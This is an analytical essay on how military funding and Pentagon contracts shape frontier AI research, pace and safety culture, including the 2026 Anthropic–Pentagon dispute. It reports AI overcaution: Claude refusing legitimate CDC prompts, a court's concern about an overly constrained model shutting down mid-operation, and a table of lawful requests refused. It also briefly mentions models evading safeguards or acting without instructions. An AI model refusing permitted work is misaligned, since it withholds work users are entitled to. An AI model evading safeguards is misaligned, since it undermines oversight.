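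Benchmark culture still has critics. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes Koch and Peterson's argument that researchers who must beat a record to get published will usually refine a proven method, and that current tests favor methods that improve with scale. *Position* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas over small gains in scores. If Koch and Peterson are right, how DARPA managed contracts in the 1980s contributed to the field's later focus on larger models, though nobody at the agency planned this.

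Military needs also influenced the choice of tasks. Much of the field worked on translating into English, while Microsoft worked on translating from English into other languages. A Microsoft researcher explained that the US government wanted to know what the rest of the world was saying, whereas the company wanted to sell products abroad.

### Driverless vehicles

In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be able to operate without crews by 2015. To attract new ideas, DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for the fastest driverless trip across about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got farther than eight miles. The next year DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's came first. In 2007 teams competed in mock city traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won.

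Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The military missed its own deadline by a wide margin, so the main beneficiaries were civilian. The prizes were also cheap, because teams and their sponsors paid most of the costs.

Civilian money also funded early work on driverless cars. From 1987 to 1995, European governments and carmakers paid for a large civilian program called Prometheus. In 1995 one of its cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly without human control. Carnegie Mellon drove a partly automated van across the United States the same year, but its laboratory had grown out of earlier DARPA work. DARPA's competitions probably led Google to invest some years earlier than it otherwise would have, mainly by gathering skilled people and showing that the problem was solvable.

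### Submarine reactors and power stations

Nuclear power is the usual example of a military choice that determined a civilian design. In the early 1950s Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, and chose one cooled by pressurized water. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in one submarine but soon replaced it. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's team, which adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

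By then American companies had more experience with water-cooled reactors than with any other kind. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold them to utilities at fixed prices, often at a loss, and gained still more experience. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for the American one around 1970. Reactors cooled by ordinary water now provide more than four fifths of the world's nuclear capacity.

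The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that reactors using ordinary water came to dominate more because of their early lead than because they were clearly superior. A submarine needs a compact reactor, whereas a power company has plenty of space and cares more about cost. But ordinary water had advantages on land too, and other designs had their own problems. Countries could also choose differently from the United States, as Canada did when it built a successful industry around heavy water. The history is good evidence that military funding decided which design matured first, but weaker evidence that civilians ended up with a worse one.

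Frontier AI is less likely than nuclear power to get stuck in this way. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, and regulators write their rules around existing designs, while AI developers often replace a model within a year. Developers also get most of their experience from commercial customers. Drones are more like reactors, because large military orders could set standards for onboard chips and control software before there are many civilian buyers.

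### What the Pentagon asks universities for

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) argues that even the Pentagon's calls for basic research draw academics into military aims. The paper draws on a search of 7,187 Pentagon funding documents from 2007 to 2023 and a close reading of a selection. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research, for example, required a connection to long-term national security needs. In a basic research call for historically Black universities, the Army suggested that laser sensing could help aim artillery.

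DARPA's funding calls are often more explicit. In 2010 it wanted a camera that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. In 2019 it and the National Science Foundation jointly sought efficient hardware that could learn from a continuous stream of data. Later calls covered drones and ships that could adjust to events their designers had not foreseen, and systems that combined machine learning with symbolic reasoning.

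Widder and colleagues find a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise an existing method, then point to a limitation, usually under battlefield conditions, that more research should remove. In a 2021 funding call, officials praised reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, for its results at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. On this reading, both successes and failures become reasons for more military research.

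Defenders reply that much of this work is general. Defense Media Network's account of DARPA's role in AI lists farm machines that spot weeds as one possible use of the pattern recognition that grew out of this research. A program that can cope with unexpected damage to a drone might also help a delivery robot. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research money from the Pentagon, requires by default that researchers be free to publish.

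A general result can still come from a project that the military chose, so this reply does not fully answer the critics. But the language of a funding call does not show how much researchers changed their plans, because professors may use military terms to describe work they already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues studied funding calls rather than funded projects, and they chose examples to illustrate a pattern, not to measure how common it was.

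Their own evidence also shows academic research influencing the Pentagon. Techniques tended to appear in Pentagon calls shortly after they became popular among academics. Officials were sometimes slow to follow. In calls from 2017 and 2018, they described deep learning as having "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out. Companies were investing heavily in deep learning at the time. If the Pentagon had still been AI's main funder, its doubts might have delayed the models it now buys.

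### Overlap with the frontier developers' own plans

How much military funding steers AI research depends on whether the military wants something different from what developers would build anyway. The table gives a rough judgment for five areas.

| Military interest | What frontier developers already want | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber operations | Models that write code and find and repair its flaws | High, except for some tools of attack |
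| Planning and logistics | Models that carry out long tasks with many steps | High |
| Autonomous vehicles and drones | Mostly models that act on computers, with some work on robots | Partial |
| Small models on board a machine | Cheaper, faster models for phones and simple requests | Partial |
| Symbolic reasoning with firm guarantees | Reliable reasoning, mainly from larger trained models | Low |

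The military has long used AI for planning. A former DARPA director said that one program for scheduling troops and supplies in the 1990–91 Gulf War had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. A developer that improves a model's planning under a Pentagon contract today would probably want the same improvement for its business customers, so the contract changes the developer's direction very little.

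Military research on small models is only partly useful for civilian AI. Methods for shrinking a model work for phones as well as drones, but a drone model must also handle vibration, radio jamming and unfamiliar sensors. Engineers working on those problems learn less that applies to general-purpose models.

Low overlap between military-funded and commercial research could be useful if commercial developers are neglecting something important. DARPA's support for symbolic reasoning sustains an unfashionable approach, much as the Navy's support did for the perceptron in the 1960s. Most such efforts will fail, and the perceptron took half a century to succeed.

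### From patron to customer

In the era of large DARPA grants, a professor who wanted an expensive computer had few other sources of funding. The federal government provided the vast majority of university research funds in computing, according to the National Research Council. Bowne observes that companies now pay for most AI development and aim it at civilian uses. The share of new North American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 44 percent in 2010 to about 66 percent in 2019, according to the AI Index (2021). In 2017, industry provided all the funding for an annual speech and language research workshop for the first time; the workshop had previously relied on government support.

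This change greatly weakens the military's influence over the frontier. If the market for general-purpose AI is worth $100 billion, a $1 billion military order makes it only 1 percent larger. The Pentagon mostly has to choose among models that companies developed for other customers and pay to adapt them. It could still change a developer's plans by promising far larger orders for something civilians do not want.

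The military has much more influence where it is still the largest customer. The proposed drone and autonomy budget could redirect many robotics companies without affecting how anyone trains a language model. The military can also easily steer university laboratories that depend on Pentagon grants, where some future frontier researchers train.

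## How military customers affect safety culture

Even a military customer that buys too little to change which models a company builds may change how carefully the company builds them. Safety culture means the habits, rules and incentives that determine how much an organization prioritizes avoiding harm. A military customer can influence it through contract terms, such as a clause on what a model may refuse to do, and the government can punish a company that rejects those terms. Developers may release models sooner because they hope for military orders or fear a foreign rival. A military customer can also insist on testing and security that most civilian customers never ask for.

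Testing requirements should make a developer more careful, and a race less so. Conditions and penalties could have either effect, depending on what the government demands. In the biggest dispute so far, the Pentagon demanded that a developer drop its limits.

### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of that dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The terms allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

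Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores assigned to them by software that came with Claude Gov, and that software could not block anything. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem, and it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

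Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones but have too few analysts to study them all, whereas a model could.

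The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and their officers, not a supplier, decide which lawful operations to carry out. It also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a military planner would understandably object. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

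On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

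### What the rival developers signed

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27. The table compares its published terms with the ones Anthropic had been working under.

| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's terms of February and March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | Many military uses, with listed exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
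| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
| Technical checks | Training, plus risk scores that Anthropic could not see | Training, plus filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Where the model runs | On Pentagon systems, outside Anthropic's control | Only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices |

OpenAI argues, reasonably, that its arrangement is safer because it can check what happens, whereas Anthropic relied on a promise. But OpenAI's contract is looser than its public pledge that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, not a human decision before every attack. OpenAI replies that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone flying through radio jamming would, but one with a working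 data link could in principle take orders from a data center. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

The agreement that OpenAI first announced did not include the ban on domestic surveillance. OpenAI and the Pentagon added it a few days later, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a widespread backlash. This suggests that public opinion can tighten a military contract. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so it is hard to know how much the new wording restricts.

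*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the eight companies that signed the classified-network agreements in May agreed to provide their technology "for lawful operational use."

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one designation rests on a Pentagon purchasing law and the other on a separate supply chain statute. Lin heard the case on the purchasing law and suspended that designation on March 26. The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to spare one company a financial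 loss by managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The purchasing law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do that. Michael had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Lin found that Anthropic differed from them only in having questioned the Pentagon and criticized it in public, so the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, such as explaining why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors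 from all business with Anthropic.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic in a 2–1 ruling. It applied a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person," not only an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation. The majority also described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

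Both courts had to consider the fact that nobody fully understands how these models work. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers said at a hearing before Lin that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check the way it would check hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit called Claude "a fundamental black box" in May. If the Pentagon can't inspect a model, it has to trust the supplier, and it is entitled to choose suppliers it trusts. But every frontier model is a black box, so that opacity is a better reason to test them all than to blacklist one company.

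Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, had called the designation "spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Whitford (2026). Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, which it could have done without designating anyone a risk.

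On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's order protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business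 with contractors.

### The price of refusing

Losing the $200 million contract threatened Anthropic much less than losing other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

Suppose another developer is deciding whether to insist on a similar limit, and believes there is a 10 percent chance that the government will respond with measures costing it $3 billion. The expected penalty is $300 million, more than the whole contract is worth. Even a company with no interest in military sales would have to take that seriously if the government could threaten its civilian business.

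The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves some of this threat in place. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain what counts as a supply chain risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

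But the punishment did not make Anthropic give in, and government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had since risen. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. A company known for keeping its limits may find it easier to hire such experts. The effect on other developers is harder to observe, because a company can quietly drop a limit to avoid a dispute, and no court record would show it.

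### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept obtained an OpenAI contract document with a disputed part that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft and agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the phrase is in no active contract with the company.

It is unclear whether the document is final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer first said it was the signed version, retracted that hours later, and eventually said it was not final. Neither side gave The Intercept the full signed text. The document is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

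The phrase could describe something sensible, since developers train public models to refuse requests that are dangerous from a stranger but routine for a soldier. A bomb disposal technician needs to know how a detonator works, and a medic may need to know what dose of nerve agent is fatal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

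The phrase could also mean a model with hardly any safeguards, as Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, reads it. The difference matters because a single refusal rate combines refusals of lawful requests with refusals of unlawful ones. Suppose soldiers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 990 are lawful and 10 are not.

| Model | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Refusal rate |
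| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public version | 200 | 9 | 20.9% |
| Version adapted to military work | 10 | 9 | 1.9% |
| Version with no refusals | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from adapting the model. But a contract that requires only the lowest refusal rate favors the version that also carries out the nine unlawful requests. A better contract would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum for unlawful ones. Someone would still have to decide which requests are lawful, and a model often has too little information about an operation to do so.

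### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and told agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

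Agencies must now ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. This may conflict with OpenAI's agreement, because OpenAI says it can update the filters around its models whenever it likes, and a filter that rejects a request blocks the system at least for that request. It is unclear how officials have dealt with this.

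NSPM-11 also has requirements that safety researchers would welcome. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must prioritize research on these qualities. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI. The plan also includes a test range if Congress funds it. Giovanni Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service."

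The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. OpenAI's contract refers to the directive's January 2023 version, and the company says a later, looser version would not change what the Pentagon may do with its models. A developer whose contract simply allows "lawful" use has no such protection, since the government can change what is lawful.

### A race between two developers

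Competition might weaken safety even if no contract mentions it. Suppose two equally skilled companies compete for one large order. Each chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its model works safely. More caution takes more time, so the less careful company is more likely to win:

chance of winning = 1/2 + k × (rival's caution − own caution) / 2

expected profit = chance of winning × (prize − chance of failure × loss from failure)

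The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much speed matters to the buyer. Let k be 1, the prize $1.5 billion and the loss from a failure $1 billion. If both companies are fully cautious, each expects to make $750 million. But if one lowers its caution to 0.75, its chance of winning rises to 62.5 percent and its expected profit to about $780 million. The rival then has a reason to cut back too. They stop when neither can gain by changing its caution alone, which happens at

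caution = 1 + 1/k − prize / loss from failure

With these numbers that is 0.5, and each company now expects only $500 million, which leaves both worse off than if they had both been careful.

| Situation | Caution of each company | Chance that the winner's model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.50 | 50% |
| The prize rises to $1.75 billion | 0.25 | 75% |
| A failure costs the company $1.25 billion | 0.80 | 20% |
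| Speed matters less to the buyer (k = 0.8) | 0.75 | 25% |
| The buyer rejects any model with caution below 0.9 | 0.90 | 10% |

A military customer can make the race less safe by placing a larger order. Fear of losing also makes it less safe. If losing would cost each company $250 million, the effect is the same as adding $250 million to the prize. If the customer sets a minimum standard, the race becomes safer and each company's expected profit rises to $700 million, because neither has to worry that the other will cut corners.

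In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. They found that more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about the other teams' progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks.

Such models depend on assumptions that only partly fit military AI. One is that caution always slows a developer down, but a developer that makes its model more reliable may also sell more of it. Another is that there is a single winner, whereas the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May. A third is that the buyer can't judge how careful a company has been, though testing might reveal it. Military orders are also still a tiny part of what a frontier developer stands to gain, so commercial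 rivalry probably affects the pace far more. Talk of an AI race with China could matter more than the orders, but politicians can talk that way without spending anything on military AI.

### What the US Navy demanded

Military customers have sometimes been much stricter than civilian ones. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and bring it back to the surface. A builder has to supply recorded evidence, such as test results, that a weld is sound, and the people who check that evidence do not answer to the manager in charge of the schedule.

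Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since its SUBSAFE safety program began, it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which the program had not certified. Better technology may explain part of this large improvement. The Navy's reactor program, which Admiral Rickover ran for about three decades, has a similar record, with no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. Rickover controlled the reactors' design and the crews' training, and personally interviewed the officers who would run them.

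Some of this culture reached civilians. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities created an institute to inspect their plants and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of a nuclear submarine, to lead it. But naval habits did not always suit a power station. The operators on duty during the accident were Navy veterans trained never to let a certain tank fill completely with water, which helps explain why they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed it.

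The Pentagon could make similar demands of AI developers. It already tests models. Before a new version of Claude went into use, the Pentagon and cloud companies ran their own evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. But the Navy had advantages the Pentagon lacks with AI. It was the only customer for nuclear submarines, so a builder could not ignore its standards and sell elsewhere. Engineers also understood what makes a pipe fail, whereas nobody can yet give comparable evidence that a language model will behave well in a new situation.

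The naval programs also protected the Navy's own sailors. A military has good reason to demand weapons that do not malfunction, but less reason to worry about the people targeted by a system that works as intended. Better testing could eventually resolve Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was mostly about reliability, but not its objection to mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective.

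### The Senate's oversight bill

A bill introduced in October 2026 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million to report to the Pentagon on their security practices and on who can access their models' weights. As Vincent explains, they would also have to disclose worrying behavior by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without instructions. A company would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of its weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior. Every 90 days it would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

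This could affect civilian AI more directly than a rule about one military product. If thieves steal the weights of a model that a developer sells to everyone, or the model evades its safeguards in a company test, the danger extends beyond the Pentagon. A developer would probably set up one system to find and record such problems across its military and civilian work.

All four developers with 2025 agreements would exceed the bill's threshold if a contract's "worth" means its ceiling, but none would if it means the money known to have been committed. A developer could also avoid the rules by staying out of the military market. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so researchers and the public might not learn anything from them.

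### Whether military terms have changed civilian AI

No public evidence shows that a military contract has made a developer's general models less safe. Anthropic kept Claude Gov and its terms separate from the commercial product. The disputed OpenAI clause also concerned special models, and OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training. A separate version limits the effect on civilians but doesn't rule it out, because the same engineers may work on both versions.

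Developers' written policies have changed more clearly. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Both signed Pentagon agreements later in 2025. This order suggests that they wanted military business, but no known contract term prompted either change. Google explained its decision partly by global competition in AI.

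In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, a military contract that at the time used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Military customers can therefore lead a company to tighten its rules or to loosen them, depending partly on how much its employees object.

Military pressure on a company's safety policy can be hard to separate from commercial pressure, as Anthropic's case shows. On February 24, 2026, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, the company published a new version of its safety policy without its earlier promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The Pentagon was demanding something else, and Anthropic said that pausing alone would achieve little while its competitors kept going. Despite the timing, the change looks much more like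 the race model than a contract condition.

There is even less evidence on staffing. OpenAI has promised to involve cleared safety researchers in its classified work, which could add to its safety staff or take people away from testing civilian models. The company has not published how many people this involves.

Anthropic's exclusion offers one way to look for an effect, because the company lost its military contract over a dispute about terms, not a change in the quality of its models. If military business had been making Anthropic less careful, its safety testing and staffing should have improved afterward relative to those of OpenAI and Google, which kept their agreements. The comparison would be weak because only one company was excluded, and a public fight with the government could change a company's behavior in other ways. It would still be better evidence than the dates of policy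 changes.

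## A worked estimate of the effect on pace

Nobody can observe a 2026 without military contracts, so estimating how far they move the date of the next frontier model requires a calculation. Moretti and colleagues estimated that private research responds to public research with an elasticity of 0.518, but applying that figure directly to frontier AI gives absurd results.

### Why the published elasticity does not carry over

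Suppose military funding of frontier research doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion a year while companies spend $100 billion of their own. A constant elasticity of 0.518 multiplies private research by 2^0.518, or about 1.43, so companies would add $43 billion in response to an extra $1 billion. Because the equation depends only on the percentage change in military funding, a rise from $1 million to $2 million would also add $43 billion. The effect in Moretti and colleagues' own example is much smaller. They estimate that if France raised its defense research to the American share of GDP, which they call "admittedly a large increase," it would get 10.3 percent more private research.

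In the OECD data, private research spending averages about 12 times public research spending. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the technology site TechSpot. That is about 3,500 times its two known military awards. The OECD averages give little idea of how companies respond when public money is such a small share of their research spending.

The dollar figure for American aerospace, about 64 cents of private research per public dollar, is more believable. Applied here, it gives $0.64 billion of private research. But the government paid for nearly half of all aerospace research in that example, and an aircraft maker may need a military contract to justify building a wind tunnel. Frontier developers build data centers without military contracts, so 64 cents is probably too high for them.

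### A model of time gained or lost

A simple model can convert military funding into time gained or lost at the frontier. Let B be companies' annual spending on frontier research, and T the time that spending takes to double. A military program adds m dollars, of which a share r pays for work that advances the frontier. Each dollar the program adds also changes companies' own spending on frontier research by c dollars, where c is negative if the program displaces such research.

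Total frontier research is then B + m(r + c). Without the program, spending would have grown to that level anyway, a little later. The wait is the number of doublings needed, multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

time gained = T × log2(1 + m(r + c) / B)

If B is $100 billion and c is the aerospace figure, a $1 billion program that pays entirely for frontier research adds 1.64 percent to that research. With T at one year, each later model arrives about nine days sooner. A $10 billion program can have the opposite effect if only a fifth of the money advances the frontier and each program dollar displaces 40 cents of private frontier research. If B is $300 billion and T is still one year, each later model arrives about three and a half days later.

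Funding speeds the frontier if r + c is positive and slows it if r + c is negative. A larger budget makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. For the 100-person company with the $10 million drone contract, r is zero because the work doesn't improve its general-purpose model. If the company puts five more people on the model at its own expense, c is 0.5. If it moves twenty people from the model to drones, c is −2.

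If the contract only raises salaries, c is −0.9, even though the company spends as much as before. The 64 cents measures spending, which is another reason to treat it as a high estimate.

The gain also shrinks unless the military budget grows as fast as private spending. If the program stays at $1 billion while private research doubles to $200 billion, the gain falls from nine days to a little over four.

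### Current spending on frontier research

B has to include experiments as well as the final training of released models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Using the smaller figure for B would make any military program look ten times as important.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's computing bill in the first half of the year went to research and less than a third to serving customers. If about two thirds of the computing still goes to research, Anthropic's research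 spending, including staff, is somewhere near $30 billion a year. OpenAI's research and development spending grew about two and a half times between 2024 and 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to about $47 billion.

That makes roughly $75 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Google, Meta and xAI do not publish comparable figures. If the three together spend about as much, B is $150 billion for 2026, though it could easily be $50 billion higher or lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing between uses, which would remove much of the guesswork.

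The growth rate is also uncertain. By You's estimates, computing spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which means it doubles every six to eight months. But frontier developers can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Nine months is therefore a reasonable value for T.

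Most of the money Congress approves for fiscal 2027 will reach contractors in 2027 or later, so it has to be compared with private spending in 2027. If private spending grew 2.5 times, it would reach $375 billion. But of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing, only $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is less than double its current rate of spending, though the company may sign more contracts. The cases below therefore use a lower figure, $300 billion.

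### Low, middle and high cases

Frontier developers are known to have received $11.5 million in military funding. If all of it paid for frontier research in 2026 and each dollar brought in another 64 cents, the frontier would move forward by about 70 minutes. If the Pentagon had instead paid the full $800 million of contract ceilings that year, the gain would be about three and a half days.

Larger sums require guesses about r and c. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for autonomy and AI helps somewhat in estimating r. About a tenth of it was for software, coordination between vehicles, and AI not tied to any vehicle. The middle case assumes all of this tenth advances the frontier, which is generous, and that crowding in and displacement cancel out. The high case assumes half of the money advances the frontier and uses the aerospace figure for c.

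The low case assumes a nearly fixed supply of researchers and chips. In the wage example with a supply elasticity of 0.2, each military dollar displaced about 76 cents of the companies' own research. But drone programs need many things that frontier developers don't, such as motors and airframes. If two fifths of the money goes to inputs that both use, c is about −0.3.

The table shows the change in the frontier's arrival date for two military budgets. The smaller is the highest amount for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under any reading of the Senate committee's draft, and the larger is the Pentagon's full request.

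| Case | r | c | $4 billion | $54.6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.3 | 1.3 days later | 18 days later |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0 | 13 hours sooner | 7 days sooner |
| High | 0.5 | 0.64 | 6 days sooner | 74 days sooner |

The 74-day effect would require Congress to approve the whole request and the Pentagon to spend half of a drone budget on frontier research, and neither is likely. With the $4 billion, the effect is less than a week in every case, and whether the funding speeds or slows civilian frontier AI depends on the values of r and c, which nobody has measured.

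If B turns out to be $150 billion, the times in the table roughly double. They also double if private spending takes 18 months to double instead of nine. If better training methods meant that a dollar of research bought twice as much progress every nine months, effective spending would double every four and a half months and the times would halve.

The model also treats all developers as one. If the leading developer accounts for a quarter of total spending, money that goes only to that developer has about four times the estimated effect on the frontier, while money that goes only to one far behind may have no effect.

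### Plenty of money, not enough chips

The model assumes that more money buys more research, but in 2026 developers often couldn't get enough chips even when they had the money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter partly because it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). This computing cost significantly more than computing under the company's multi-year contracts.

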